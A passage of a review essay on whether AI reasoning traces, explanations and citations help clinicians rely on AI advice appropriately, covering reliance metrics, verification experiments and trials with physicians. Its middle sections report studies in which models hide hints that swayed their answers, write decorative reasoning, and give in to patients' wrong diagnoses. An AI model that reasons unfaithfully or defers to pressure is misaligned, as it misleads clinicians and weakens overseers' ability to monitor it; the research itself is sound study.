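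A more basic objection is that both ratios depend on outcomes. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance. They imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the AI would count as appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which a person should follow the AI whenever she can expect it to do better than she would. The ratios are still useful for comparing two displays over many cases, but they are a poor way to judge a physician who followed a well-tested agent and could not have known about her patient's ventricle. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, finds that research on their validity across fields is still limited.

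### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

A clinician can do badly by following the AI too often or too rarely. She can also follow it about as often as she should, but for the wrong patients. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two losses by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who draws the best possible conclusions from the same information and must choose between the human's first answer and the AI's. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI.

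They calculate four scores, which here are numbers of right decisions in 100:

- The baseline, R₀, is the better of always following the human and always following the AI. In the example this is 80, because the physician alone is right 70 times and the AI 80 times.
- The benchmark, R, is what the ideal decision-maker achieves by choosing case by case.
- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the most she could achieve if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person did.
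- The behavioral score, B, is what the real person achieved.

Calculating R requires knowing what information was available. Suppose the physician could see from each file whether the patient had heart disease. Among the cases where the physician and the AI disagreed, the AI was right for 18 of the 20 patients without heart disease but only 2 of the 10 with it. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI for those 20 patients and keeps the physician's answer for the other 10, which gives 18 + 8 = 26 correct decisions. Adding the 60 cases where both were right brings R to 86.

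When the physician saw only the AI's answer, she switched to it in 10 of the 30 disagreements. She would do best to make all 10 switches for patients without heart disease, and 9 of them would be right. She would keep her own answer for the other 20 patients and be right for 1 of the 10 without heart disease and 8 of the 10 with it, so Rᵐ is 60 + 9 + 1 + 8 = 78. When she also saw the trace, she switched 20 times, as often as the ideal decision-maker.

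| | Answer only | Answer and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (R) | 86 | 86 |
| Constrained benchmark (Rᵐ) | 78 | 86 |
| Behavioral score (B) | 76 | 80 |
| Lost by relying too little or too much (R − Rᵐ) | 8 | 0 |
| Lost by failing to tell cases apart (Rᵐ − B) | 2 | 6 |

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by R − R₀, the most that combining the human and the AI could add (here 6), and call the results reliance loss and discrimination loss. In the example, the trace removed all the reliance loss but tripled the discrimination loss. The physician now follows the AI as often as she should, but she follows it in five cases where it is wrong and rejects it in five where it is right. Raising or lowering her general trust in the AI would not help. She needs information that distinguishes one patient from another, which the file already contained in this case.

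This distinction changes the interpretation of some published results. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve their decisions, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that participants followed the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from either problem. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's accuracy were better at telling good advice from bad than people who saw a heat map of important words.

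These calculations depend on a good estimate of the benchmark, which is hard to get when every case is different. Guo and colleagues mostly used a method that treats the observed outcomes as if someone could have predicted them, which makes the ideal decision-maker look better than she could be. They report that a more cautious method, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions. Their approach also assumes the person must choose between her own answer and the AI's. In medicine the best choice is often neither, as when the physician postpones both drugs for a few minutes to do an ultrasound.

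### What a convincing trace is worth

Telling cases apart takes evidence that differs between right and wrong advice, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let C mean that the trace looks convincing to the physician. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the advice is right, given a convincing trace, is

P(right | C) = P(C | right) × P(right) / P(C)

The same formula holds with "wrong" in place of "right". Dividing the first by the second removes P(C), which leaves

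P(right | C) / P(wrong | C) = P(right) / P(wrong) × P(C | right) / P(C | wrong)

The left side is the odds, after the physician has seen the trace, that the advice is correct. The first fraction on the right is the odds before she saw it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio Goldman used for a second expert's agreement, applied here to a convincing trace.

In the 30 disagreements, the AI was right 20 times and wrong 10 times, so the odds that it is right are 2 to 1 before the physician looks at a trace (ignoring, for now, what she knows about heart disease). Suppose she finds the traces convincing for 90 percent of the right answers and 90 percent of the wrong ones, or 18 right answers and 9 wrong ones. A convincingly explained answer then has a 67 percent chance of being right, which is the same 2 to 1 odds. After a month of such traces, her rating of the system could rise from 4 to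 6 on a seven-point scale, but she would have no better reason to follow any particular recommendation.

Now suppose that only 30 percent of wrong answers come with a convincing trace.

| Traces in the 30 disagreements | AI right | AI wrong | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| Unconvincing | 2 | 7 | 22% |

The likelihood ratio of a convincing trace is now 3, so it raises the odds that the AI is right to 6 to 1. An unconvincing trace is even more useful, because it lowers the odds to 2 to 7. If the physician follows the AI when the trace convinces her and keeps her own answer otherwise, she is right in 18 + 7 = 25 of the 30 disagreements. With the uninformative traces, she could do no better than follow the AI every time and be right in 20.

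A trace with a likelihood ratio of 1 can still raise accuracy if it persuades someone to follow a good adviser she has been following too rarely. But telling her how often the adviser is right would have the same benefit, without giving her the false impression that she had checked the case. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. If most of the advice was right, following more of it would be enough to produce such a gain.

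Guo and colleagues make the stronger claim, in a footnote, that an explanation only repackages the facts of the case and the AI's recommendation, so it could never change the decision of an ideal decision-maker who has already seen both. This seems right for a heat map over words the reader can already see. It is less convincing for an LLM agent, whose log and retrieved documents can contain information the physician did not have, such as which records the agent never opened. The physician is also not an ideal decision-maker. She has only a minute or two, so a trace that directs her to the right line in a long record could help her even though she already had the record.

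### When checking is worth the trouble

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which explaining AI advice did not significantly improve people's decisions. One possible reason is that people do not check the explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking whether they are accurate or logical.

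Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance results from people weighing the effort of each option against its benefits, and is not simply how people think. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or just accept it, which takes almost no effort. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, few people will check. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

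They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In the first study, some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the path to it highlighted. Seeing the path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit on small and medium mazes, but it reduced how often they did so on the largest ones (50 by 50 squares). The researchers had expected an effect on medium mazes too, so their theory did not predict where the benefit would begin. In the later studies, over-reliance fell further when explanations were easier to read, and also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

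For the emergency physician, choosing a drug for a common rhythm problem is like solving a small maze. She can think through the choice about as fast as she can read five steps and open two citations, so she has little reason to read them critically. A complicated chemotherapy plan is more like a large maze, where a good trace could save a lot of work. But she might not recognize a bad step outside her own field, whereas anyone can see that a path crosses a wall. The people who would save the most time with a trace may therefore find its steps hardest to judge.

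The mazes were also unusually well suited to checking. Whenever the AI was wrong, its highlighted path visibly went through a wall. In terms of likelihood ratios, this made the explanation about as informative as possible to anyone who followed the path to the end. The trace for the patient with the weak ventricle contains no such visible error, because its mistake is an omission.

Fok and Weld put this requirement at the center of their theory, arguing that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Most explanations in the experiments describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by marking the most influential features. But an AI can give a wrong answer for a reason that looks good, and a faithful account of that reason makes the answer more convincing. It can also be right for a bad reason, which may lead the reader to reject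 a correct answer. For a single decision, they consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. Even an explanation that the AI made up afterwards is useful if it lets the reader confirm the answer.

Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In all five results where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so the pattern may look somewhat stronger than it is.

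The evidence needed to verify an answer also depends on the question. A path through a maze is enough to prove that there is a way out, but to check that it is the shortest, the reader would also need to see the shortest paths to the other exits. Recommending a drug is usually like claiming that a path is the shortest. The five steps support verapamil as an accepted choice for a stable patient, but the physician wants to know whether it is the best choice for this one. She could check that more easily if the trace gave the case for and against each option, including what would make verapamil dangerous.

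Fok and Weld make an exception for factual questions whose answer is in a trusted source. A reader can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from one sentence in a reliable biography. Citations offer clinicians a similar check for general questions, as long as the cited passage contains the claim. For a fact about a patient, the physician would need an equally direct link to the relevant line of the patient's record. Some questions allow little verification even in principle, because chance partly decides the outcome. For example, nobody can confirm on the day of treatment that a tumor will respond.

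### Mazes, hotel reviews and hospitals

Most of this evidence comes from people without special training who judged hotel reviews, solved puzzles or predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Physicians know far more about their task and are accountable for the result, so they might check more carefully and notice errors that an online participant would miss.

The researchers acknowledge part of this. Schemmer and colleagues note that recruiting participants online might limit how far their findings apply, although people in online communities often have to spot fake reviews. Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that few people solve mazes with an AI outside a laboratory, but they chose the task because it needs no expertise and they could vary its difficulty precisely. They point out that experts also make errors of judgment, citing surveys that found a diagnostic error rate of 10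 to 15 percent in medicine, with three quarters of the errors attributed to cognitive causes. Fok and Weld's table includes one medical task, the treatment of sepsis, where explanations did not help the person and the AI do better together than either alone.

These replies make it plausible that the same mechanisms operate in hospitals, but they do not show how large the effects are there. It is also hard to predict whether physicians would check AI advice more or less than people who are paid a few cents per answer, because physicians have more to lose from a mistake but less time. Researchers have since measured RAIR and RSR in physicians and given clinicians deliberately wrong advice, so the evidence no longer comes only from maze experiments.

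A trace with a likelihood ratio of 1 is uninformative to any reader, but the same trace can have different ratios for a cardiologist and an online participant. A cardiologist may question step 5 because it recommends verapamil without mentioning how well the heart pumps, while someone else finds the same step reassuring. To measure how informative a trace is in a hospital, researchers have to show right and wrong recommendations to the clinicians who would use it, with the time they would normally have.

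## Tests on model outputs: whether the steps are faithful and the sources support the claims

Researchers can learn a lot about a model's reasoning trace before any clinician reads it. They can change one detail of a question and see whether the reasoning changes too, or check whether a cited page supports the claim it is cited for. They can repeat these tests thousands of times, which would be impractical with physicians.

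### How the hint test works

A chain of thought comes with no independent record of how the model reached its answer, so researchers cannot simply compare the two. Instead they plant an influence themselves and see whether the model reports it. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, say, C.
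3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the remaining chains of thought mention the hint.

If a hint changes 40 answers and 10 of the 40 reasoning chains mention it, the score is 25 percent. *CRoS* (2026) makes the test stricter by using only wrong hints and questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, so a new error probably comes from the hint. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model could pick the hinted option in a multiple-choice question by guessing. A chain counts only if it includes an acknowledgment that the hint influenced the answer.

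Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A too often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. They almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations and instead justified A on its merits. On questions about social stereotypes, the models justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

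In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether newer models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, disclose more of what influenced their answers. As *Lie to Me* (2026) describes, they added six types of hint to exam questions and gave them to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. On average, Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

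OpenAI researchers have since reported somewhat better results on a related measure, whether a reader of the chain of thought can work out what a model did. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor. The tests used the raw chain of thought, which vendors now mostly hide, so outsiders cannot easily repeat them on current commercial models.

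*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* criticizes the hint test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short account of a decision leaves something out, so an omission does not prove that the stated reasons played no part. This is a fair objection to treating the score as a general measure of honesty, and *Lie to Me* cites work in which different measures of faithfulness disagreed on the same data. But the objection matters less to a physician, who can be misled by an omission even if everything the model reports is true.

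### Results on medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a hint test on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The hint named an answer directly, for example "The correct answer is option B."

| Model | Chose the wrong answer that the hint named | Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost none |
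| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost none |

The models answered 86 to 92 percent of the questions correctly without hints, and wrong hints lowered their accuracy by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the other models, but when its explanation mentioned the hint, a reader would at least have a reason to doubt the answer. The 51 percent is not directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' 25 percent, because Afolabi and colleagues counted mentions in all explanations, including those where the model did not follow the hint.

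The hint also resembles an answer key, so there is some reason for a model to rely on it. A physician is more likely to write "I was thinking of adenosine", which may influence the model's answer less.

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues had the models give up to five reasoning steps, each with a phrase copied from the question. They then blanked out one phrase at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10 percent of the removals changed the answer. They took this as a sign that many steps were justifications written after the fact.

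That is possible, but exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One of the study's questions describes a baby with recurrent infections, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells. The hair and the blood smear both suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, so a model that used both could lose either one and still give the same answer. The researchers acknowledge that removing one step at a time misses such combinations. They also report that blanking a phrase corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones. However, each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

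Another approach is to change a detail in the question and check whether the reasoning reflects the change. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, reversed the severity of a condition, negated a finding, or changed the patient's age or sex. In 72.9 percent of these edits, the answer stayed the same and the chain of thought never mentioned the new detail. In one example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about chronic mountain sickness. The model still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

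Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. A chain that doesn't reflect a patient's new age may therefore do no harm if age doesn't affect the answer. The mountain sickness example is worse, because the reasoning is about a disease the question no longer mentions. The 72.9 percent figure comes from 11 fairly small models, because the researchers could not read the chains of the three commercial models they tested.

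Xu and colleagues found that corrupting the models' written reasoning steps, or not asking for them, did not reduce accuracy, so the models apparently did not need the steps to answer these multiple-choice questions. They might need them for a problem that requires several calculations in a row, and the steps would then be more likely to reflect how the models reached the answer.

An answer can be wrong even when its reasoning trace is perfectly faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) evaluated models on 150 medical exam questions and found that correct answers often had less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. This may be because a model can recall the answer to a familiar question and then write steps it did not need. If the pattern holds more widely, faithfulness alone would have a likelihood ratio below 1 for correct advice.

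All these results come from exam questions or short quizzes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers assess clinical reasoning. It describes Afolabi and colleagues' removal experiment as the closest thing to a solution, but notes that nobody has extended it to free text or to records that follow a patient over time.

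### When faithfulness matters to a clinician

Faithfulness hardly matters for much of the trace in the adenosine case, because the physician can check the ECG and the patient's asthma herself. This is why Fok and Weld ranked verifiability above faithfulness for single decisions.

Faithfulness matters more when checking the steps cannot reveal something that influenced the answer, such as her own opinion. Suppose she writes that she is about to give adenosine and asks whether the agent agrees. It agrees, and correctly explains that adenosine is the standard first drug for this rhythm. Its agreement adds no evidence if it would have agreed with whatever drug she named, though she might take it as a second opinion. In that case the agent is like Goldman's disciple who repeats his teacher.

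Models give in to users, although newer ones do so less. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), nine models played a clinician talking to a patient who insisted on a wrong diagnosis. After three rounds of pressure, the models had switched to the patient's diagnosis in 23.2 percent of all conversations, and in 32.1 percent of those where that diagnosis closely resembled the right one. In these harder conversations, the two best models still switched, Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7 percent. Some models also accepted a disease that the researchers had made up. Gemma-3-27B did so half the time, but Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

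The way users frame a question can also make the answer less safe. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 in conversations where the user's view of a treatment either matched the evidence or did not. Another model, acting as the judge, classified 5.1 percent of conversations as unsafe when the view matched the evidence and 14.4 percent when it did not. The judge's overall classification matched that of human annotators in only 73 percent of pilot conversations. Neither study measured whether the models disclosed the user's influence on their answers, and both simulated patients. A model might defer more to a physician, or it might receive better-informed suggestions from her.

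The timing of a suggestion can matter too. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that made-up evidence increased agreement with the user when it appeared in the opening question, but reduced agreement when it came after the model had answered. A physician could therefore ask for a recommendation before mentioning her own plan. She can do this without extra effort and without having to trust the model's account of what influenced it.

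A patient's race is harder to deal with, because it may already be in the record. If race influenced the choice of drug, the trace could give five correct steps about asthma and heart rhythm without mentioning it, and the physician would find nothing to object to. A hospital could test for this by submitting many records twice, changing only the patient's race, and comparing the recommendations.

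Xu and colleagues did something similar with age and sex. Depending on the model, accuracy on the original and altered questions varied by 9 to 30 percentage points. Some of these changes may have been medically reasonable, since age and sex affect which diseases are likely. The differences can be found without a faithful trace, but someone with clinical knowledge would have to decide which were justified.

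### Building the rationale from the decision

Another way to get a faithful rationale is to compute the decision from the recorded steps. VERDICT, a system described in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), does this to match patients to clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria into logical conditions and looks for each one in the patient's record. It marks each condition as observed, filled in by an explicit rule, or unresolved. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then decides whether the patient is eligible. A second solver finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision. Finally, a language model puts the result into prose.

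This design would work for the patient with the weak ventricle if someone had given the system a rule against verapamil for such patients. Without an ultrasound report, it would mark the state of the ventricle as unresolved, list a normal ventricle as an assumption, and could point out that a weak one would reverse the recommendation. The physician had to supply that missing premise herself. But someone has to write the rule in advance, and although clinical trials come with a list of entry criteria, a physician choosing a drug in an emergency has no complete list of everything that might matter.

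VERDICT's developers tested whether the stated reasons for rejecting a patient determined the decision. They edited the record to remove those reasons and ran each system again. VERDICT reversed its decision in 84 percent of the edited cases, compared with 27 to 65 percent for ordinary language-model matchers, depending on the system. Because VERDICT's solver always follows the conditions it receives, its failures came mostly from faulty edits or from misreading the edited record. After adjusting for edits that a clinician considered invalid, the developers put VERDICT at 81 percent and the best alternative at 73 percent. VERDICT's lead is less certain than it appears from the raw figures, because the uncertainty ranges overlap widely (56 to 95 percent for VERDICT, 65 to 82 percent for the alternative).

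VERDICT was also at least slightly more accurate than the other systems on both sets of test cases. In one set of 363 cases, it disagreed with the official labels on 59. The developers attributed 31 of these disagreements to differences in how VERDICT and the labels handled missing information, and only 10 to mistranslated criteria.

Only one clinician rated the rationales. The clinician compared VERDICT with two language-model matchers, on 16 patient-trial pairs per matcher, without knowing which system had written which rationale. VERDICT won 13 comparisons and tied 3 against one matcher, and won 11, tied 2 and lost 3 against the other. For actionability, which covers unresolved information and what would change the decision, the clinician gave VERDICT an average of 5.00 on a five-point scale and the first matcher 3.12. These differences are large, but another clinician might find a list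 of assumptions less useful.

### Whether cited sources support the claims

A citation is easier to test than a reasoning step, because the source exists outside the model. Wu and colleagues automated this test with SourceCheckup, described in *Nature Communications* in 2025. A language model splits an answer into separate statements. The software then retrieves the cited pages, and the model checks whether they support each statement. A statement counts as supported if at least one cited page supports it. The model's judgments matched the consensus of a group of doctors 88 percent of the time.

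Between 50 and 90 percent of the answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their own sources. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30 percent of its statements still lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If its answers were of similar length, more than half the statements in those answers were unsupported. A physician who finds one unsupported statement would therefore have good reason to doubt the others in the same answer.

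Vendors have since replaced the models in this audit, so its percentages are a poor estimate for current products. An unsupported statement can still be true. For example, verapamil would be dangerous for a patient with a badly weakened heart even if the agent had cited the wrong page for that warning.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

If software can find unsupported statements, it can also try to correct them before a clinician reads the answer. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking*, developed a method that does this in five steps:

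1. A language model answers the question with the help of passages from medical guidelines.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, the smallest statements that one can check on their own.
3. For each fact, the software retrieves new guideline passages, and the model labels the fact true or false.
4. The model rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

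They tested it with GPT-4o on questions about breast and prostate cancer. The answers contained a median of seven facts. Medically trained raters then judged the labels and the final answers.

| Questions | False facts caught | "False" labels that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set used to tune the method | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Separate test set (60 questions) | 47% | 100% | 12% | 2% |
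| Real tumor board cases (80) | 44% | 97% | 40% | 6% |

The gains were largest in the most realistic cases, which came from meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment together. One scientist with medical training rated these answers under a physician's supervision. Four physicians independently rated the separate test set.

When the method labeled a fact false in the last two sets, it was nearly always right, so clinicians would have good reason to pay attention to that label. A "true" label was much less informative. In the tumor board cases, 56 percent of false facts and almost all true facts received one, which gives the label a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If 6 of every 100 facts were false, 3 or 4 of every 100 labeled true would still be false, and a clinician who saw a row of green check marks beside an answer could easily assume there were fewer errors.

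The method also links each fact to a guideline passage. In a test of this feature, the best variant ranked the correct passage first 75 percent of the time and in the top three 92 percent. A display of the top three passages would usually include the right one, but the clinician would have more to read.

Checking one claim at a time also misses claims the answer should have made but didn't. The five steps in the adenosine case could all pass, since each is true. To catch the omission, the software would have to identify what else must be true before this patient can safely take verapamil, and then search his record as well as the guidelines.

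### Claims that resist a verdict

Labeling every claim true or false assumes that each claim has a definite answer and that the evidence can supply it. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decide less, communicate more*, found that medical experts often could not label claims this way. They asked five experts to judge claims from Reddit health forums, using ten summaries of randomized trials that software had retrieved for each claim. After two rounds of practice and discussion, each expert judged the same five claims. In 20 of the 25 verdicts, the expert found none of the summaries relevant.

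Sometimes a suitable trial is unlikely to exist. One person with epilepsy wondered whether grapefruit changes how seizure medicines work, but the researchers knew of no trial that had tested this and thought one might not be feasible. Other trials would be unethical, such as one that assigned people to smoke to study the harm. Other claims were too vague to judge. The experts could not agree, for example, on what someone meant by writing that herbs can help with "regulating the cycle". They could also disagree about a claim they understood in the same way. If pineapple juice eases sinus trouble slowly, one expert might call the claim that it works within days a small error, and another might call it a harmful falsehood.

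The experts' agreement on the overall verdict was low, with a kappa of 0.12 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This figure probably overstates their disagreement. Kappa can be low even when nearly everyone gives the same verdict, because the agreement expected by chance is then high. In this study, all five experts found no relevant evidence for three of the five claims. Joseph and colleagues also note that experts who chose different labels often gave similar explanations and accepted each other's reasoning.

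An LLM agent's statements to a physician are usually more precise than forum posts, and guidelines cover many questions that trials do not. In Vladika and colleagues' study, physicians agreed with one another 85 percent of the time on questions written to match the guidelines. But clinical advice can also be vague. "Adenosine is unsafe in asthma" could mean that no one with asthma should receive it or that doctors should watch patients with severe asthma closely. A checker that labels the sentence true has assumed one of these meanings without stating which. Joseph and colleagues would prefer that the system ask what the user means and say when it finds no relevant evidence. For a physician in a hurry, a plain statement that no trial has tested the drug in patients like hers may be more useful than a verdict.

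### From outputs to decisions

Physicians and laypeople can also judge the same output very differently. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three models' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

Even an expert's preference may have little to do with whether the advice is right. VERDICT's decision disagreed with the reference label in 16 of the clinician's 32 comparisons, yet the clinician preferred its rationale in 13 of those 16. The clinician was not necessarily mistaken, because the labels came from a panel of language models and some cases allowed either reading. VERDICT's developers warn that a formal-looking trace may lead reviewers to check the underlying evidence less carefully. The clinician only compared rationales and did not have to treat anyone.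 Researchers have since begun to study clinicians' decisions directly in a trial of atomic fact-checking.

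## Experiments on visible reasoning: whether showing the steps improves decisions

Before language models could write out their reasoning, researchers were already testing whether explanations help clinicians. Many of these experiments used image classifiers, programs that take an X-ray or a scan and return a diagnosis or a probability. The classifiers' explanations were usually pictures, such as a heat map over the part of the image that most influenced the result.

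### Pictures as explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants what was causing patients' acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with picture explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations may have reduced the harm slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

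This is discouraging because the explanations did reveal the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to ignore the AI's conclusion about the patient's breathing.

Highlighting can also make physicians quicker to agree with AI advice. In an experiment with simulated AI advice, 220 US physicians read chest X-rays. Some saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical example of the disease. When the advice was right, 92.8 percent of diagnoses were correct with the box and 85.3 percent with the typical example. When the advice was wrong, 23.6 and 26.1 percent were correct, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes tended to agree with the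 advice after less thought, whether or not it was right.

Showing clinicians a visual explanation sometimes adds almost nothing to the benefit of the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and adding a heat map raised it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain. A heat map shows which parts of a scan the program used, but not how they led to its prediction. Written steps might help more, because they can give a medical reason that the clinician can dispute.

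### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, which gave 2,020 diagnoses. One group worked without AI. The other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different form: a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, and one diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

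| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw the steps also did 7.2 points better than those who saw the short answer, although the true difference could be anywhere from 0.3 to 14.2 points. This is the most encouraging result so far for showing physicians an AI's reasoning.

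The short answers averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step explanations, and some gave brief reasons. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, a woman has a mass in an eye that has been blind for years, and further masses in her liver. The short answer already links the two and suggests a melanoma that has spread from the eye. The step-by-step version names the diagnosis first and then lists the findings that support it, so it resembles an explanation written for the reader rather than a raw chain of thought. This makes the experiment more relevant to hospitals, because many current products could display about this much explanation at most.

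Spitzer and colleagues believe the steps helped radiologists judge when to follow the AI and when to override it. They counted how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the AI's, depending on whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right.

| AI's diagnosis and explanation | Matched the short answer | Matched the first of five | Matched the step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
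| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Showing the AI's reasoning steps prevented over-reliance much better than showing a ranked list of diagnoses. With the list, radiologists usually repeated the AI's mistake. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of other diagnoses. This is a useful warning for designers, who might think a ranked list is the safest format because it resembles how doctors are taught to think.

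Compared with the short answer, however, the steps made no clear difference to how often radiologists followed wrong advice. About three in ten did so with either format. The figure for the steps comes from only four patients, because GPT-4 was right about the other 16, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

The main difference was in cases where the AI's diagnosis was right but its explanation was wrong. In those cases, 94.0 percent of radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when they saw the steps, compared with 81.2 percent when they saw the short answer. This improved their accuracy, but it is little evidence that they were catching errors in the reasoning, since those who gave the AI's diagnosis either missed the errors or accepted the diagnosis despite them.

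Some of the benefit also came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 for steps changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and it diagnosed one more patient in 20 correctly. When GPT-4 was right, about nine in ten radiologists were too. When it was wrong, about three in ten repeated its mistake, so at most seven in ten could be right. The extra correct diagnosis would therefore account for at least 1 point of the 7.2-point advantage, and for as much as 4.5 points if almost no radiologists found that diagnosis without help.

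Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. After they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the steps as with the short answer. They also compared the formats using only patients for whom all three were right or all three were wrong. For these patients, radiologists were right 94.0 percent of the time with the steps, 89.6 percent with the short answer and 95.8 percent with the ranked list. The difference between the steps and the short answer was not significant. This comparison was meant to exclude cases where the formats gave different advice, but the researchers point out that it also excludes the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

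After another adjustment, for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics, the advantage over the short answer was 7.0 points, with a range from −0.9 to 14.9. The paper gives the same numbers for a second comparison, so one of the two may be a misprint. Either way, the advantage over the short answer is less certain than the advantage over no AI.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so their reliance fell short of Schemmer and colleagues' standard in every format. RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated because the radiologists did not give a diagnosis before they saw the advice. The matches also do not measure whether radiologists who overrode a wrong diagnosis replaced it with the correct one.

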